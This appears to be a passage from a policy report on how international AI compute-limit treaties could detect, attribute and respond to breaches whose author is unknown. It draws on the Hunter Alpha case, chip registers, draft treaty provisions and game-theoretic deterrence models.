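Monitoring might miss a breach until the resulting model appears. This has not happened yet because no AI limit is in force, but in March 2026 the public tried to guess who had made an anonymous model.

The model, Hunter Alpha, appeared on 11 March on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many AI models. *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, a Reuters article by Baptista (2026), reported speculation that the Chinese company DeepSeek was testing its next system. The developer was actually Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, as Baptista reported on 18 March in *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4 is revealed to be from Xiaomi*.

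Many people had suspected DeepSeek because they were already expecting a new model from it. In the deterrence model, too, evidence that fits several parties raises suspicion most about the one that already looked most likely. The people who suspected DeepSeek were at least right about the country. Xiaomi also had no agreement to break and little reason to hide for long, whereas a government that had broken a compute cap would have strong reason to let someone else keep taking the blame.

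Both the model's origin and whether anyone had breached the limit would be uncertain. A model's abilities are indirect evidence of how much computing power went into it, and better methods keep reducing the amount required. An unexpectedly capable model might come from a prohibited training run or from a more efficient legal one. Somebody could also have trained it before the limit took effect, or stolen it from the developer that did.

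Records of who holds AI chips could shorten the list of suspects. If experts judged that a model had taken 10²⁶ FLOP to train, its developer would have needed about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of their top speed. Relatively few organisations have access to that many chips. But if the true figure were ten times lower because the developer had found a more efficient training method, the list could be much longer, and experts might wrongly exclude the real developer.

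### How often a breach would be anonymous

The table compares the signals by the suspects that each would leave:

| Signal | What it shows | Who remains suspect | What would narrow the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total chip count | Chips are missing | Any member, non-members, smugglers; perhaps nobody | A register of individual chips |
| Register of individual chips | A chip is not where it should be | The last registered holder, a thief or a later buyer | Sales records, inspections |
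| Satellite images | A large undeclared site in a known country | Owner, operator, user and any foreign sponsor | Permits, chip purchases, inspections |
| Electricity records | A large, constant load at one address | Data centres and other heavy users of power | Satellite images, a site visit |
| One site of a larger network | Unregistered chips and their host state | The organiser and its government | Links to other sites, staff testimony |
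| Mismatch in a monitored data centre | Records and declared work disagree | The operator or a customer; perhaps nobody | Repeated checks, comparison with other data centres |
| Whistleblower or intelligence | Usually a named project | The accused, unless the source is wrong or lying | Physical evidence that others can examine |
| Model of unknown origin | Somebody has a model that may be prohibited | Anyone with enough chips, or a thief | Chip accounts, intelligence |

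Only the total chip count and the model of unknown origin inherently fail to show who breached a limit. Satellite images that reveal a site also show which state hosts it, electricity records give an address, and checks inside a monitored data centre identify its operator. Whistleblowers usually name the organisation they accuse. The ten-state total from the earlier examples is therefore unrepresentative of most AI monitoring. A breach in one country would usually leave different evidence from a breach in another, which is roughly what pairwise identifiability requires.

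A large training run at a single site would probably not stay anonymous for long once detected. The members would more likely have an incomplete or disputed answer about who ran it. They might know the country but not the user, or know the operator but be unable to rule out a fault. If the user was a foreign customer, they would also have to decide which government to hold responsible.

Small or scattered projects are more likely to be truly anonymous. Below about 10 megawatts, satellites and power monitoring are much less reliable, so members would depend more on chip totals and people willing to report what they know. As the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls, more breaches will be of this kind. A chip register would help most if members set it up early, because it would record who held the chips before anyone had a reason to hide them.

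## Treaty proposals: how AI agreements would respond to a breach with no known author

Researchers who propose AI agreements have written far more about finding a breach than about responding to one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs or data centres and leaves the response to future work. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six provide for challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice, and four include kill switches for AI chips. Both are useful only once someone suspects a particular site or set of chips.

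Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss fitting AI chips with a security processor that would let owners prove how they use the chips. In their section on attacks against this system, they concentrate on detection and assume that retaliation can deter any attack that members of an agreement can detect. But some of the attacks they list would have no obvious culprit. For example, someone might tamper with the processors during manufacturing. If inspectors closely examined one finished device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered devices. They still wouldn't know whether the factory, a testing facility or a foreign agent on the staff of either was responsible. Aarne and Petrie would also assign finished devices to customers at random, so that nobody could arrange to buy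 a tampered batch. This makes tampering less useful, but it also makes a customer who receives a tampered device no more suspect than any other.

How often members would face a breach without a suspect depends partly on what they limit. Baker and colleagues note that a cap on owning chips is relatively simple to verify, because inspectors only have to look for undeclared computing power, not check how operators use the rest. Unlike checks on declared data centres, however, that search can uncover a breach without a suspect.

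### Escalating when the evidence is unclear

Baker and colleagues suggest five increasingly severe responses to an ambiguous finding. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, which in arms control is often the job of a permanent commission of experts. If the answer left doubts, they would investigate the suspicious facility or organisation more closely, perhaps by interviewing more of its staff or checking more of its chips. They could then ask for access that the agreement normally rules out. For example, if a compliance test ordinarily showed them only whether a developer had passed, they could ask for more detailed results and eventually might read the developer's code. In an extreme case, they could demand that the suspect turn off some or all of its AI data centres during the investigation. Finally, the members could impose part of a penalty, or the full penalty with some probability.

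Partial penalties are meant to stop a state from breaking the rules through a series of small, ambiguous violations. Suppose a state commits five violations, and inspectors are only 20% sure of each one. If the members punish only when they are more than 50% sure, the state may escape punishment every time. If each finding brings a fifth of the full penalty, the five add up to the full penalty for one proven violation.

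Every step assumes that inspectors know whom they suspect. If the evidence points to no one, the members must apply each step to everyone or to no one. Asking all ten states in the earlier example for clarification would burden them little, but a precautionary pause would shut down AI data centres in all ten. Partial penalties would not deter a breach. In the earlier calculation, each state had to lose one unit after a bad signal for the threat to work. If the members divided a one-unit penalty among ten suspects, each would lose only 0.1. Taking the full unit from each would restore the deterrent but would be collective punishment.

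Investigating everyone is more promising, because it can shorten the list of suspects. Suppose a quick inquiry clears each innocent state with probability 80% and never clears the violator. On average, fewer than two of the nine innocent states would remain under suspicion alongside the violator, and inspectors could concentrate on the remaining suspects. If the alarm was false, all ten states would be innocent, and the inquiry would leave an average of two under suspicion.

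The innocent states would also have to reveal more about their AI industries. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that information collected to check compliance can expose a country's bottlenecks, how quickly it could mobilise its computing power and which facilities do national security work. Governments that fear spying restrict access, which raises doubts about their compliance and leads others to demand more access. An anonymous breach could start this cycle in every member state at once. A government that refused extra inspections to protect a military secret would look much like one hiding a breach.

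Daley recommends that members agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences, such as more inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. He considers a single hidden data centre a problem of detection, but a training run split across several companies or countries a problem of accounting and attribution. He leaves open whom the parties would trust to judge ambiguous evidence, since no technical protocol can decide that for them. His main example is an agreement between the United States and China, so each government would have only one other member to suspect.

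### Making each state responsible for its territory

Investigators who find a prohibited training run may still not know whether the cloud company, its customer or a government was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, which they should notice before foreign inspectors do. Suspicion would then fall on the party named in the report or, if there was no report, on the company or government that should have made one.

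A host government's failure to report a secret project is stronger evidence of its involvement when an innocent host would probably have noticed the project. Suppose inspectors initially put the chance that the host was involved at 30%, and assume that a guilty host would never report the project. Silence raises that chance to only 52% if an innocent host would have noticed and reported the project 60% of the time, but to 90% if it would have done so 95% of the time. Reporting duties therefore provide better evidence about a large data centre than about a few racks of chips in a rented warehouse. In practice, a guilty host might also report its customer to shift the blame once discovery seemed likely.

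A treaty can remove the need to prove complicity by requiring each state to prevent breaches on its territory. Under general international law, a state is responsible for its own agencies, but for a private company's conduct mainly if it directed or controlled that conduct, or later adopted it as its own. A state violates a duty to prevent breaches by failing to act, whoever committed the breach. The International Court of Justice used similar reasoning in the *Corfu Channel* case. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters badly damaged two British warships. The court never established who had laid them, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships.

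Scher and colleagues require governments to prevent breaches throughout their draft treaty. For example, governments may not exceed the training ceiling or let anyone within their jurisdiction do so. The commentary on the draft's research restrictions gives the example of a company in one country with an employee in a second who remotely operates chips in a third. Each state would be responsible for stopping the part within its jurisdiction. The draft also removes most arguments about intent, because it treats any unauthorised AI development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

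Under a duty of prevention, investigators need to establish where a breach took place, which is usually easier than establishing who ordered it. But the duty doesn't help with a shortfall in a chip count or a model of unknown origin, since neither shows where the breach took place. It could also encourage a violator to put its data centre abroad and leave the host to take the blame. A penalty large enough to deter a government's own secret project would be far too harsh for a government whose police had missed someone else's. One solution would be a modest penalty for failing to prevent a breach, a much larger one for taking part, and a reduction for hosts that help trace the organiser.

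### Inspections and protective actions in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose a dispute procedure that begins with an accusation against a named state. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the accusation and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the treaty's US–Chinese Executive Council to examine the case or approve a challenge inspection. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours after the Council calls for an inspection. In the meantime, officials from a member state may inspect people and vehicles leaving the site.

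Each member could face up to 20 such inspections a year, a high number by historical standards. Daley recalls that in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

An unexplained gap in a chip count does not fit this procedure, because there is no state to accuse and no site to inspect. A member could send the same question to all the others, but every government would probably deny responsibility. The draft's other sources of information would matter more. It offers asylum to whistleblowers, draws on intelligence from national agencies, and gives the United States and China everything that the treaty's technical body learns. Any of these might identify a suspect, and only then could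 the formal procedure begin.

The United States or China could use its seat on the Council to veto an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself, so attributing a breach to either country would not be enough. Other members lack that veto, although an inspected state must approve the inspectors.

Scher and colleagues' draft provides a way round the veto. If there is credible evidence that a state "or other actor" is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules, any member may take Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, destroying hardware by military force. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The member that acts must publicly identify the activities and equipment it is targeting, but not their owner, so a government could destroy an illegal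 data centre without knowing who ran it.

Two other provisions don't require proof against anyone. If monitors cannot get enough assurance that chips in a declared data centre are being used legally, the operator must turn them off. The head of the technical body can also tighten the limits on training and unmonitored chips immediately, for 30 days, if waiting would create a security risk. Stricter limits after an anonymous breach would be a mild collective response, and innocent states would lose some permitted uses of AI. The new limits would not stop a violator that was ignoring the old ones, but they might make its hidden chips easier to tell apart from legal chips.

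### Which punishments can be aimed

The possible punishments differ in what the members must know before using them:

| Response | What the members must know | Who else bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming AI development | That somebody breached | Every party, and the rest of the world if the race ends in catastrophe |
| Stricter limits for all | That somebody breached | Every compliant party |
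| Refusing to sell chips | The responsible state or buyer | Chip sellers and innocent customers in that state |
| Economic sanctions | The responsible state, company or official | The states that impose them |
| Disabling registered chips | Which chips | Other customers who use them |
| Sabotaging or attacking a site | Its location | The host state and people nearby |

Baker and colleagues list responding to non-compliance in kind as an enforcement option. If the culprit were unknown, that would mean all parties resuming development, and a government might not carry out such a dangerous threat. In Gan's model, a country that discovers a secret advance restarts development only if the strategic position it could recover outweighs the extra cost and risk. With the model's illustrative values, the country has a 60% chance of surviving a race and would then get half of a prize worth 4, for an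 expected gain of 1.2. Development costs and the added risk to everything else it values total 0.8, so it restarts. If the chance that a race ends in catastrophe rose from 40% to more than about 53%, with the other values unchanged, the country would not restart.

Gan also runs the model with the much higher risks of the scenario it is based on, in which a race that starts immediately has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leading country would rather keep waiting than answer a breach by restarting, so its threat to restart does not deter breaches. After 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, the risk from a race has fallen enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement can last only until month 10.4. Fear of a catastrophic race therefore gives states more reason to comply with an agreement but makes them less willing to punish a breach by abandoning it.

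The draft treaty makes it difficult to leave. A state that wants to withdraw must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or permanently disable its large AI chip clusters. Scher and colleagues want to prevent one withdrawal from setting off others. They recognise that leaders might still have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

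Refusing to sell chips can be aimed at one state, but it works slowly. The violator can keep using the chips it already has, which typically last a few years according to Scher and colleagues. Most training runs are far shorter. Export controls may therefore do more to prevent the next breach than to stop the current one. They would also do less harm to a state with its own chip factories.

Scher and colleagues mention several stronger measures that they leave out of the draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres, or put important data centres in third countries that could seize them. They could also require new AI chips to have locks that stop them working unless several parties regularly renew the chips' licences. These locks could partly replace attribution, though older chips would not have them. If a chip's registered holder could not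 produce it for inspection, the members could refuse to renew its licence. The chip would then stop working even if nobody knew where it was, unless whoever had it could defeat the lock.

To sabotage an AI project, an attacker needs to reach its computers but does not necessarily need to know who owns them. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), proposes that states threaten to sabotage a rival's project, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, attacks on its data centres, to deter attempts to dominate AI. Baker and colleagues cite it among their sources on enforcement.

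The threat could deter even an owner that expected to remain anonymous. Suppose a secret project costs 1 and would be worth 1.5 if it succeeded. If other states had more than a one-in-three chance of finding and destroying it in time, its expected value would be less than its cost, so a selfish government would not start it.

This works only if the attack comes early enough. As Daley observes, members that discover a prohibited run after the violator has trained and copied the model have learned of it too late to stop it. Destroying the data centre would not destroy the copies, and members would probably need to know who had the model before they could find them. Sabotage is also the most dangerous response to get wrong, because the site might turn out to be legal, or the host might be an innocent country that regarded the attack as an act of war. Under the draft, members agree not to retaliate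 against justified Protective Actions, but countries outside the treaty would not have agreed to this.

### How long the members can search

Every targeted response must wait until the members know enough to choose a target, and the violator can keep training while they wait. Gan's two-country model gives a rough idea of how much that delay matters. The response window is the time one country has to detect the other's secret program and react before that program catches up with the leader's frozen frontier. With Gan's illustrative payoffs and monitoring costs, cooperation needs a window of at least 6.89 months. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring than the two countries are willing to pay for.

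The trailing country's catch-up time starts at 12 months and shrinks as the pause goes on. After month 18.9, it is too short to sustain cooperation. The agreement ends sooner if the other country needs time to restart its own program. Cooperation lasts until month 14.8 with a one-month delay and until month 10.9 with a two-month delay.

With only two countries in the model, Gan doesn't consider the time needed to find a culprit. Applying the model to a larger group is therefore an inference and not one of its results. If the members refuse to respond until they have identified the violator, their search has the same effect as a delay in restarting. A search of two months would make any discovery in the last two months before catch-up useless. The longest search that still leaves the necessary window is the catch-up time minus 6.89 months, assuming that everything else happens instantly:

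| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Longest search, main example | Longest search, matched safety research | Longest search, half the monitoring cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 24 | 5.7 | none | 0.3 | 2.3 |

In the fourth column, both countries also commit to the same safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable and reduces the necessary window to 5.44 months. Halving the cost of monitoring reduces it to 3.45 months. Scientists took a year to trace the CFC-11 emissions after reporting them, which would be too long in every case.

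Even when a search is short enough for deterrence to remain possible, it increases the monitoring needed to deter a breach. At the start of the pause, a three-month search would shorten the window from 12 months to nine, so the members would need a third more monitoring. Closely matched rivals would have even less time. In Gan's example of a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, catching up takes only 4.4 months. Cooperation is impossible in that case at the normal monitoring cost, even without a search. At half that cost, the members would have about one month to find the culprit.

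The exact figures depend on invented payoffs and on the assumption that briefly overtaking the leader is decisive. The model also leaves out false alarms, which would give members a reason to spend longer checking the evidence. But the direction of the effect is clear as long as a secret program keeps advancing while the others look for it.

Only a targeted response has to wait until the culprit is found. In Gan's model, members respond by restarting development, which a larger group could do without knowing who had cheated. They could set a deadline and resume development if they had not found the culprit by then. The draft by Scher and colleagues would not allow this, because its 12-month notice period is as long as the follower's catch-up time at the start of the pause. Its members would have to rely on finding the project in time to stop it. If a treaty did allow a restart, members could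 prepare for it during the search. If preparations took two months and the search took three, the total delay would be three months instead of five.
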